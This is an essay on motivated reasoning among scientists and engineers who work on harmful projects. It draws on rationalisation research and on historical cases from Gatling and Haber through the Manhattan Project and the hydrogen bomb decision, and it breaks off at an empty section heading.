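# Why engineers and scientists rationalise work on harmful projects

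## When a reason for harmful work is a rationalisation

Chemists have developed poison gas, physicists have designed hydrogen bombs, and programmers have built systems for watching people who had no say in it. Many of them could foresee the harm, and a good number left letters, memoirs and interviews explaining why they did the work anyway. Since the 1950s psychologists, and later economists, have run experiments on how people arrive at such explanations. The subject is still relevant in 2026 because some of the people who build advanced AI systems also say that these systems could cause a catastrophe.

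A *harmful project* is work that its critics, and often its own staff, expect to do serious harm to others. Such work may still be justified. A weapon that shortens a war may be worth building, for example, though people disagree in good faith about which weapons those are. A *rationalisation* is a reason that someone adopts or keeps because it supports what they already want to do. It is a form of *motivated reasoning*, which means gathering and weighing evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one wants.

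*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) explains how this happens through the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and is given a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once. By the time she has walked off with the money, she has told herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't sell newspapers, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that nearly everyone would do the same. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen a stranger keep the $20. Her wish for the money is no evidence that keeping it is fine, but it makes her favour that conclusion and then accept weaker arguments for it, and she never includes the wish among her reasons.

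Dana isn't lying. Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that someone who rationalises must accept, at least for the moment, that her reasons support her position. An engineer who tells a reporter that a product is harmless while knowing otherwise is lying, and may not be rationalising at all. Rationalisation also differs from honest error, as when an engineer trusts a badly run safety test but has no stake in the result.

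Someone who weighs the drawbacks openly may end up doing the same thing as a rationaliser. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed computer science students about their job searches, and one respondent wrote: "More money (and to an extent, prestige) means further compromised morals. Unfortunately". One may dislike the trade, but it is not a rationalisation, because the respondent states the motive openly and anybody can argue with it.

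### Why exposing the motive does not refute the argument

A rationalisation can be true. Schwitzgebel (2007) observed in *What is "Rationalization"?* that a person may be rationalising even when the justification is sound, because the fault lies in how they came to use it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, which is tempting when the speaker owns stock in the company. If a well-paid engineer says that her product saves more lives than it takes, her salary has no bearing on whether the claim is true, but it does affect how far her word can be trusted. A listener who learns of the salary should check the figures instead of treating her confidence as evidence.

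Critics may be tempted to rationalise too. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that being too quick to conclude that other people are rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, a comfortable way to avoid answering them.

### Three motives, and why technical work is a hard case

Three motives account for most rationalisation among technical workers: material stake, intellectual appeal and loyalty. A *material stake* is what a person gains from the work in pay, equity, career or standing. *Intellectual appeal* is the attraction of a problem because it is new, difficult or elegant. *Loyalty* may be to colleagues or to a country. All three appear in Abdalla and colleagues' survey of 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked pay first among the job considerations, with an average rank of 2.31 out of 7, and ethical concerns last among the named ones, at 5.01.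 Some added mental stimulation as a consideration, and others said of military work that it would be an honour to serve their country.

Wanting any of these things isn't shameful, and a country's need can be a good reason to build a weapon. A motive becomes a problem when people use it to settle a question it has no bearing on, such as when they take the elegance of a design as evidence that it will be used well.

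Ellis (2018), writing with Schwitzgebel, argued that rationalisation, like crime, needs a motive and an opportunity. Technical work provides plenty of opportunity. The harm is usually a long way off, and several of the students said that their comfort with a military contractor would depend on what their own team was building. The harm is also uncertain, which makes it easier for people to believe what they prefer. *Diverging Decisions?*, a review of research on jury verdicts, describes how people interpret new evidence to fit the verdict they already favour, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. Mock jurors did this even after a warning. Many people also share in causing the harm, so each can truthfully claim a small part in it, or can say that somebody else would have done the job (the *replacement excuse*).

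Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that people who reason for a living would notice their own rationalisations. They cite research in which the tendency to favour one's own side was largely independent of intelligence, and experiments in which the order of a set of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers as much as anyone else. Afterwards, the philosophers were also at least as ready as others to endorse a principle that fitted the swayed judgement. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also suggest that cleverness may make matters worse, since a clever person can find more arguments for whatever they want. The evidence on that point is mixed. *Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's political beliefs after new information with those of an ideal unbiased reasoner. It found little sign that analytic thinkers strayed further in the partisan direction, and they tended to land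 closer to the ideal. Analytic skill may well help, then, but it would be rash to assume that a physics doctorate prevents rationalisation.

### Three questions and a job offer

Suppose a company offers Marta, who writes mapping software, twice her salary to build a system that locates mobile phones. The company sells the system to police forces, and according to press reports, some of them use it to find journalists. The technical problem is the most interesting she has seen in years, and two old friends already work there. She accepts. She says she did so because the company has a review board that can refuse customers, and an engineer who cares can strengthen it from inside.

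*Did the reason come before the choice?* If Marta asked about the board at her first interview, and would have turned the job down on a bad answer, the reason helped her choose. If she first learned of the board from the welcome pack, it can't have helped. Her choice should be dated from when she began to want the job, which may be weeks before she signed anything. A reason found later can still be a good one. People often feel sure of something and work out why afterwards, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't object to that where the original confidence had good grounds.

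One test of a reason is whether the person would still accept it if it counted against doing the work. Marta believes that one engineer can change what the board does. Presumably, then, one engineer can also make the system better at finding journalists, which is a reason to stay out. If she rates her influence as large when she thinks about safeguards and negligible when she thinks about the product, she is applying two different standards. Another test is whether she would accept this reason from a stranger she had no wish to excuse, which Dana would not have done.

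*Does the work stop when the reason lapses?* Suppose the company abolishes the board eighteen months in. If Marta resigns, or at least starts looking for another job, her reason was part of why she did the work. If she stays and explains that a competitor would only sell the police something worse, she has replaced her reason without changing what she does. The new reason may be true, and someone should check it, but her friends shouldn't expect her to leave if they refute it.

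Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two similar tests. Without these justifications, would the person still have believed the conclusion about as firmly, on other grounds or on none? And without the preference, would the justifications have seemed good enough? They offer the tests as diagnostics, not as a definition. A determined rationaliser sometimes gives up because he can find nothing even minimally plausible to say, and another happens to find an excellent argument. They also describe "basis shifting", in which someone starts out biased, looks into the matter, and by luck finds fully adequate grounds, which then become the real basis of the belief. Marta might have done that. Or she might have a mortgage, know that her reason no longer holds, and stay without deceiving herself. Bad answers to the three questions justify suspicion, but the argument itself still has to be examined.

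### Can rationalisation be useful?

The psychologist Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that rationalisation exists because it is generally useful, though most writers treat it as a vice. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, with no reasoning behind it. For example, an infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. It can then make up the belief that heights are dangerous, adopt it, and use it in later planning. The belief is a fiction as an account of why the infant moved, but it is useful because the instinct evolved in response to a real danger, and rationalising makes that information available to reasoning.

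The journal printed many replies alongside the article. Ellis and Schwitzgebel answered that the typical case is like Dana's, where the excuse comes before the act and gives permission for it. They added that such excuses spoil argument between people, since the reason someone gives isn't the reason they hold the belief. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz compared beliefs to a map, and argued that someone who draws in what they would like to find will plan badly, even for their own goals. Jesse Graham, a psychologist, pointed out that groups rationalise together, and that the resulting stories can bind a group closely at the expense of the truth. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objected that the supposed benefits of rationalisation depend on the domain. Driving to work gives constant feedback, but choosing an education or saving for retirement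 gives hardly any, and people do these things too rarely to learn from them.

In response, Cushman conceded that there are at least two kinds of rationalisation: a "self-benefitting" kind, which draws real information out of instinct and habit, and a "self-serving" kind, which sticks "a fraudulent label on a jug of rotgut". He also accepted that people rationalise before acting as well as after. He still maintained that the self-benefitting kind exists and that a single mental mechanism might produce both.

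For harmful projects, the concession matters more than the original thesis. An infant's fear of edges is trustworthy because ancestors without it tended to fall. Nothing comparable has shaped an engineer's attraction to a well-paid and fascinating job, and if the harm falls on strangers, the engineer may never hear about it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis do describe one benefit of rationalisation that could also apply here: a research community may gain from stubborn advocates who defend unpopular ideas for longer than is reasonable. That works only if somebody else can refute the bad ideas. They add that it works poorly when everyone is biased in the same direction, as might happen in a laboratory where everyone holds equity.

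### What testimony, surveys and experiments can show

Letters and memoirs record the reasons that people gave. Dated ones can also show when a reason first appeared and what the writer did once it no longer applied. It is harder to tell whether the reason motivated the writer. In a well-known 1978 experiment, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right, but gave other reasons for their choice. Many psychologists concluded that people mostly guess at the causes of their own choices. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, replies that people may have access to a cause they fail to mention, and that asking why they preferred one of several identical pairs is a silly question that invites silly answers.

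Newer evidence also suggests that people can know what drives their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed on nine features, then say how much each feature had counted. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by the choices at 0.80 on average in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, the figure was 0.57. Participants' reports were more accurate than those of outside observers who had seen the same choices, and more accurate than a panel of decision scientists had predicted. These results are a reason not to dismiss people's testimony. But guilt might distort the testimony of someone who joined a weapons programme, and it is unlikely to have affected reports about rental homes.

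Surveys can measure how often people give a reason if the respondents are representative. Abdalla and colleagues relied on volunteers and say their sample is too small to represent computer science students in general. Their questionnaire asked students about any conflict between their stated concerns and the companies they had applied to. The students gave their explanations after applying, so the survey can't establish whether they had those reasons in mind beforehand. Of those who had expressed a concern and applied to a company connected with it, 55% said they were now less likely to apply there, but this is only a prediction of their own behaviour.

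Experts may also understate the dangers of their own field because they worry about how their answers will be used. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey on vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy whatever it reached, and on whether technology could ever trigger it. Some of the experts approached declined to take part because they feared the press would use the results to make existing physics experiments look dangerous. The paper suggests that the same fear may have led some respondents to give low estimates, probably without noticing, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The low estimates may also simply be correct.

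Experimenters can assign a motive at random and measure its effect on belief. The effects tend to be modest. Stafford calculated their size in the classic studies. In one, experimenters tricked participants into thinking that they had picked one holiday destination over another, and their ratings shifted by about 0.07 on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. Two founding studies from the 1950s found shifts of about 11% and 13%. These shifts were measured at a single point in time, so they reveal little about how common rationalisation is or how long it lasts. Cushman answers that laboratory choices are arbitrary by design, so people sensibly learn little from them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that slight biases at many successive steps can add up to a large effect, which would fit a career better than a laboratory session. Either explanation could be right, but studies this short can't settle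 the question.

Motivated and sensible thinkers can also look the same from outside. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, address this problem by varying the order in which people receive information. An ideal reasoner reaches the same belief in either order, so if order makes a difference, a motive triggered by the earlier item may have influenced how the person interpreted the later one. Historians can't run this test on a physicist who heard about the laboratory before the casualties.

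## Arms inventors, Fritz Haber and the atomic bomb, 1861 to 1945

Historians can check whether makers of weapons gave their reasons before or after they did the work. Makers of weapons have also often justified their work by predicting that a new weapon would make armies smaller, end the war sooner, or frighten everyone out of fighting, and historians can check whether those predictions came true.

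### Three predictions about war

The American inventor Richard Gatling explained why he invented the hand-cranked Gatling gun in an 1877 letter, quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling and His Gun*. In 1861 he was living in Indianapolis, where he watched troops leave for the Civil War and come back wounded, sick or dead. Most of the deaths were from sickness. It occurred to him that a gun that let one man do the fighting of a hundred would "supersede the necessity of large armies", so fewer men would face battle or disease.

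Gatling wrote this to a friend some fifteen years after his first patent, according to HistoryNet, so it is a recollection. The American Society of Arms Collectors' *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (1991) gives a plainer origin, in which Colonel Benjamin Harrison, a friend and later president of the United States, encouraged him to turn his inventiveness to weapons. Both stories may be true. In August 1877 the treasurer of the Gatling Gun Company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, whose workers had recently been on strike, to recommend the gun. Harry's Place's *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) reproduces the letter. Four or five employees could work a Gatling, the treasurer wrote, and it would "clear a street or track, and keep it clear". Gatling's own letter also presents the gun as a way for a few men to do the work of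 many.

Armies did not shrink once they had machine guns. All the major armies in the First World War had them, and the countries that fought it mobilised more than sixty million men. Gatling had assumed that the amount of fighting would stay the same while the number of men fell. But an army that gets a hundred men's fire from one soldier can still keep the other ninety-nine, and it has more reason to do so when the enemy has the same gun.

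Alfred Nobel, the Swedish chemist who invented dynamite, reportedly told the Austrian pacifist Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses would, because civilised nations would dismiss their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, places the remark at a meeting in Zurich in 1892, but only as something Nobel "is said to have told her". National Geographic (2017) places it in a letter. The exact wording is therefore uncertain, but the belief is much better attested, since Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother, finds it often in the correspondence with Suttner.

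Dynamite was used mostly to build tunnels and canals. But in 1887 Alfred Nobel applied for a patent on ballistite, a nearly smokeless military powder, and in 1894 he bought the Bofors gun factory. He also wrote to a friend that he wished a new Mephisto would carry off the other arms makers to hell. Peter Nobel's explanation is that Alfred saw his own motives as an inventor's, and so different from theirs.

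The First World War began eighteen years after Nobel's death, and high explosives killed millions of people, yet no nation recoiled from war as he had forecast. A defender could reply that he was describing a weapon that didn't yet exist. Scholars still disagree about whether nuclear weapons have kept the great powers from fighting each other, but even if they have, that doesn't justify his work on ballistite.

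Fritz Haber, the German chemist who won a Nobel Prize for making ammonia from nitrogen, directed the first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. The best-known account of how he justified using gas comes from Otto Hahn, a younger chemist he recruited for the gas troops. In memoirs published more than fifty years later, Hahn recalled objecting that the Hague Convention banned poison, and Haber answering that the French had started it and that gas would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. Hahn joined the gas troops, so the argument also excused his own work there.

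The war lasted another three and a half years. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers but was never decisive. Haber blamed the generals, who had treated Ypres as a trial and kept too few reserves to push through the gap. He may have been right about that attack. But the plan was weak from the start because it depended on the enemy not copying it. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and the British were using it by September. When gas failed to shorten the war, Haber went on to develop worse gases. The physicist James Franck also served in Haber's gas unit, and thirty years later he argued against the use of the atomic bomb.

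### A reason that could run out

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help. It is more revealing than any of these predictions because many of its scientists joined out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and that reason could cease to apply.

Richard Feynman, then a graduate student at Princeton, at first turned the work down when a colleague described it to him. He recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that he went back to his thesis for about three minutes, then began to pace the floor and think about Hitler with an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Liverpool, took most of 1939 to decide. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he described agonising for months before settling on the idea that an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using its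 own. He asked his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, who declined to advise him but said he would not take part himself. Rotblat made up his mind when Poland fell. Other physicists refused outright, among them Max Born and Lise Meitner, as Marnham mentions in *Shadow of the Bomb*.

Feynman and Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb was not a rationalisation in 1939 or 1942, because they had it before they chose and it led them to do something they didn't want to do.

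Germany gave up on building a bomb in 1942, but the Allies found this out slowly. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and gathered evidence that there was no large German bomb project. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, kept hurrying to finish it. They tested one on 16 July, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August.

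The German danger was never the only motive for the men in charge. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the project's military committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less from a dud than the Germans would. IEER's *Always the Target* recounts that Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed when an interviewer showed him this decades later. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking over.

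Byers also quotes a memorandum that Groves wrote on 27 March 1945, after talking to the undersecretary of war. They agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also recorded a material stake in using the bomb, writing that any flinching would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

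The project still had its purposes in May 1945. But the reason many of its scientists had given themselves for working on it no longer applied, and their superiors had no interest in pointing that out.

### Rotblat's departure and the people who stayed

Rotblat went to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. He left at the end of that year, the only scientist known to have done so on grounds of conscience. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes what led him to leave. In March 1944 Groves said over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of an arms race after the war. Rotblat came to think that if the bomb was taking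 the Americans this long, the Germans were unlikely to be ahead. When it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat then asked why others who had joined for the same reason didn't leave too. The answer he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were correct, and felt that they should enter the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others were persuaded that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and would wait until peace before working to prevent its further use. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide.

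The list comes from a man who had made the opposite choice and was recalling events from forty years earlier. Security officers had also forbidden him to discuss his reason for leaving, so he had to rely on conversations from before he asked to leave and from long afterwards. The list is still useful. If he reported the careerists correctly, they weren't rationalising, and neither was the student who admitted that more money meant compromised morals.

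Curiosity was a strong motive for the scientists (Oppenheimer later called a design for a different bomb "technically sweet"), but they justified the work by promising to debate the matter later. By the time of the test, it was too late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic energy, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, and the bombing of Hiroshima came three weeks after the test. Few of the scientists can have known of the recommendation, but they did know that the Army was building the bomb to use it.

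Accounts disagree about why Rotblat left. The Independent attributes his decision to the general's remark about the Soviet Union. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* treats the remark and the talks with Bohr as the two main factors, and the news about Germany as the final trigger. A writer who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat until days before his death reported in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that the remark shocked him but did not make him leave, and that he left because of the Alsos evidence.

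The dates are also a problem. In his 1989 interview Rotblat said that Chadwick told him in October 1944 that the Germans weren't working on a bomb. The historian Martin Sherwin, who was interviewing him, pointed out that this was before Alsos had its evidence, but Rotblat was certain of the month and supposed that intelligence had known something earlier. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of his account. For example, he wrote that a box with all his documents disappeared on a train to New York, yet a large number of his Los Alamos papers are now in an archive in Cambridge. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his leaving "far more complicated" than the "moralistic account" of 1985, though "no less noble".

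Rotblat had other reasons to go home. His wife was in Poland and he had no news of her, which became the official explanation for his departure. According to Brown, Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British physics in having him back at Liverpool. Rotblat therefore had less to lose by resigning than a young American with nowhere comparable to go, although his resignation did lead to a dossier accusing him of spying for the Soviets.

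Rotblat said he had come to Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, and he left within weeks of learning that there wouldn't be one. But he learned this from Chadwick, who received intelligence that most people at Los Alamos did not. Until then he had been unhappy but had kept working because, as *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him, he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". A colleague who still worried about a German bomb at Christmas 1944 was in the same position as Rotblat had been that summer, but nobody could be in that position after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945.

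### "Impact of the Gadget"

In early 1945, Robert Wilson, a former pacifist who led the research division at Los Alamos, put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled that Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the security officers would make trouble. Wilson held the meeting anyway. Perhaps twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer attended and dominated the discussion.

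He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and that if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible, they would organise the peace in ignorance. The scientists distrusted the military and suspected that it would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed to finish the bomb, if only so that the world could make peace with full knowledge. Wilson later introduced this conclusion with the words "We came to the rationalization".

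The argument is clever, but it applied only until the San Francisco conference ended. The conference ran from 25 April to 26 June, and the bomb was first tested on 16 July. By then the delegates had signed the charter without knowing about the bomb, as Wilson's group had feared. If the conference was their reason to keep working, somebody should have called another meeting in July. The argument could be stretched to cover later talks, since the United Nations took up atomic energy in its first resolution, in January 1946. But if people can stretch a reason whenever its deadline passes, it will never give them grounds to stop. The argument also justified only a demonstration of the bomb, which Wilson himself wanted, and not the destruction of a city.

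Wilson came to regret staying. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) collects some of his later remarks. He said he had thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". He would have liked to think he'd have left when Germany fell, and he couldn't understand why he hadn't, except that leaving "simply was not in the air".

In a BBC interview broadcast in 1981, Feynman said that he had acted immorally in forgetting why he had joined the bomb project, and that when Germany was defeated it never occurred to him to reconsider. An acquaintance told Web of Stories that Feynman described the others on the project as so caught up in its "technical wonder" that they hardly noticed their original reason was gone. This differs from rationalisation because Feynman had stopped looking for any reason to continue, rather than adopting a bad one. If he had written down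 a condition for stopping when he joined, it might have reminded him to reconsider.

Enjoyment partly filled the gap. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, collect testimony from people who lived at Los Alamos, where the average age of the scientists was 29 by one count and 24 by another. Bethe called it "really the great time of their lives", and one scientist's wife doubted that she would ever again live among such friendship. Wilson said that Oppenheimer's charisma soon caught him up. In 1982 he remembered feeling about a foot taller in Oppenheimer's presence, which must have made it hard to win an argument with him. People do colour their memories of a successful youth, but some of these witnesses were horrified by the result and still remembered having fun.

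### Why Chicago argued more

Dissent was more organised at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had worked out how to produce plutonium for the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven led by James Franck, by then an exile from Germany, sent the secretary of war a report arguing against an unannounced attack on Japan. The committee wrote that such an attack would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed revealing the bomb with a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead.

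Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the report with a covering memorandum that, in Byers's reading, was meant to blunt its effect. Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, answered that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July the physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, collected seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

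Byers suggests that the difference arose because Chicago had largely solved its main problems and had time to think about the post-war world, while Los Alamos was short of time. Feynman's testimony fits this explanation well, but several other facts fit it less well. In 1989, Rotblat remembered evenings at Los Alamos when twenty or more people discussed politics, including whether to divide Germany after the war. They had time to talk, but they tended to avoid discussing the bomb at those gatherings. The Army also restricted discussion at Chicago by ordering the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, an order they ignored.

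Leadership may have mattered as much as time. When Szilard sent his petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who thought scientists should not use their prestige for politics, and the petition went no further. Compton disagreed with Franck but passed his report to his superiors. Years earlier, Franck had joined the project on the understanding that, if America got the bomb first, he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level. He had already seen one wonder weapon fail to shorten a war, but we can only guess whether that influenced him.

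The Chicago scientists had already made their main contribution to the bomb when they objected to its use. None of them had to abandon an unfinished experiment to object, as a physicist at Los Alamos would have. They also didn't all agree. When Compton had 150 of them polled in July, 23 chose whatever military use would bring surrender fastest. The largest group, 69, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though that phrase could mean many things. Spare time is only a plausible part of the explanation, because there are just two laboratories to compare and they differed in many ways.

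### The case for finishing the bomb

A physicist at Los Alamos who asked himself honestly on 9 May 1945 whether to go on could have found good reasons to do so. The United States was still at war, and anyone who had joined to help win the whole war, not only the part against Hitler, still had that reason to continue. Soldiers and civilians were dying on Okinawa. An invasion of Japan was due to begin on 1 November, and commanders expected terrible losses. The alternatives to invasion would also kill many people. Fire-bombing had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night that March, a blockade would starve the civilians who survived the bombing, and people under Japanese occupation across Asia would go on dying for as long as the war lasted.

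He might also have reasoned that others could use the same physics to build a bomb. Teller made this case afterwards in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, saying that Los Alamos ensured the United States got the bomb before the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their own in 1949. But Teller also said that the American success had made it clear to everyone that a bomb was possible, which complicates his argument.

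The best reason to stay on the atomic bomb project was probably that building the bomb didn't commit anyone to dropping it on a city. I think this was decisive for many who stayed.

The Franck committee needed a finished bomb for its demonstration, and so did Wilson. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on that committee, later told the Academy of Achievement that young people who think the bomb was a mistake hadn't lived through the time when the Allies thought they were losing the race with Hitler. Bernard Feld, a graduate student at Los Alamos, said in a 1980 interview on History Matters that he had few reservations about the bombing of Hiroshima but profound ones about Nagasaki.

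The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Historians still dispute how well the survey's own interviews support that conclusion. The physicists couldn't have settled the question. Oppenheimer's panel had seen no acceptable alternative to using the bomb, but he admitted in 1954 that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

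The case for finishing the bomb is strong, but the case for dropping it on a city without warning is much weaker. Some physicists probably thought through the case for finishing it, and they had a sound reason to stay after Germany surrendered. Feynman, by his own account, never considered that argument, so he deserves no credit for it.

### What the German physicists told each other

The Farm Hall transcripts are a rare record of people still working out a justification. From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Most of the scientists had worked on uranium during the war. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

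On the evening of 6 August the prisoners heard about Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist of the German project, at first refused to believe that it was a uranium bomb. Otto Hahn, who had served in Haber's gas unit and later discovered nuclear fission, told the others that if the Americans had one, the Germans were all second-raters. Within hours Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist close to Heisenberg, suggested a kinder explanation, that they had failed because the physicists hadn't wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn said he didn't believe that. Erich Bagge, another prisoner, thought it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them.

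Heisenberg's remarks that evening suggest more ordinary causes. He said he and his colleagues wouldn't have had the courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. He also greatly overestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, then produced a much better estimate about a week later. Some historians think he had already known a more accurate figure and kept it to himself, but most infer that he had never done the calculation properly.

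Weizsäcker developed his version further, saying history would record that the Germans under Hitler had developed a peaceful uranium engine while the Americans and the British made a ghastly weapon. This was partly true, since the Germans had worked on a reactor and hadn't built a bomb. But they never got the reactor running, and the German army had initially supported the research because it was interested in weapons. Max von Laue, a physicist at Farm Hall who had taken no part in the uranium work, wrote in 1959 that his colleagues had developed this *Lesart*, or reading of events, in conversation over meals. Weizsäcker took the lead, and Laue heard nobody mention an ethical point of view.

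The transcripts show when the explanation took shape and how Weizsäcker's colleagues received it before they had a public to persuade, but they can't show what he privately felt in 1942. They are also selections, mostly in English translation, and men who have just learned that they lost a race may say things they don't mean.

Outsiders had little chance of checking such stories. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* explains that much of the original German data stayed classified until the 1970s, and that the uranium went to the Americans, the Soviets or the black market. So when Heisenberg wrote in *Nature* after the war that the material for his last reactor had been "just insufficient" for a self-sustaining reaction, hardly anyone could contradict him.

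## The hydrogen bomb and the appeal of an elegant design, 1949 to 1996

In 1949, some of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb had to decide whether to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Their reasons are easier to date than those of the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos in 1945, because they wrote down their objections before the work began in earnest and several testified under oath in 1954 about how their views had changed.

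The hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the "super", uses the energy released when light atoms fuse. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer whether to pursue one.

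### The advisers' objections

The eight members of the General Advisory Committee who met on 29 and 30 October 1949 all opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted attack on the problem had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They objected mainly to the weapon itself, which had no upper limit on its power and would kill civilians over hundreds of square miles.

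Six of the advisers, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that if the Soviets did build one, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to make American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They proposed asking other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. The same report recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield, so the advisers' objections were not pacifist.

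Oppenheimer had been less sure beforehand. Eight days before the meeting he wrote to Conant that he doubted "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. But he also wrote that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". His main worry was that Congress and the military had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet bomb. Hans Bethe and Teller visited him that month, and Bethe recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)* that he left unable to tell which side Oppenheimer was on. Oppenheimer later testified that the committee's unanimity had surprised him. His change of mind in 1951 may therefore have been smaller than the language of 1949 suggests.

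President Truman rejected the advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead. According to Oppenheimer, the committee never mentioned the moral issues again and advised only on how to proceed with the work. Truman's decision ended the moral argument. Elegance can't have done so, because nobody had a good design at that point.

### The design of 1951

During 1950, new calculations made the existing plan look worse and worse. In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach. Oppenheimer chaired a two-day meeting about the programme at Princeton that June. Bethe presented the idea there because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from Bethe.

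Gordon Dean, then chairman of the commission, testified that everyone at the meeting was enthusiastic and that afterwards "the bickering was gone". He said Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean had committed the commission to a new plant that it had no money for in its budget. The first full-scale test took place in November 1952.

### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

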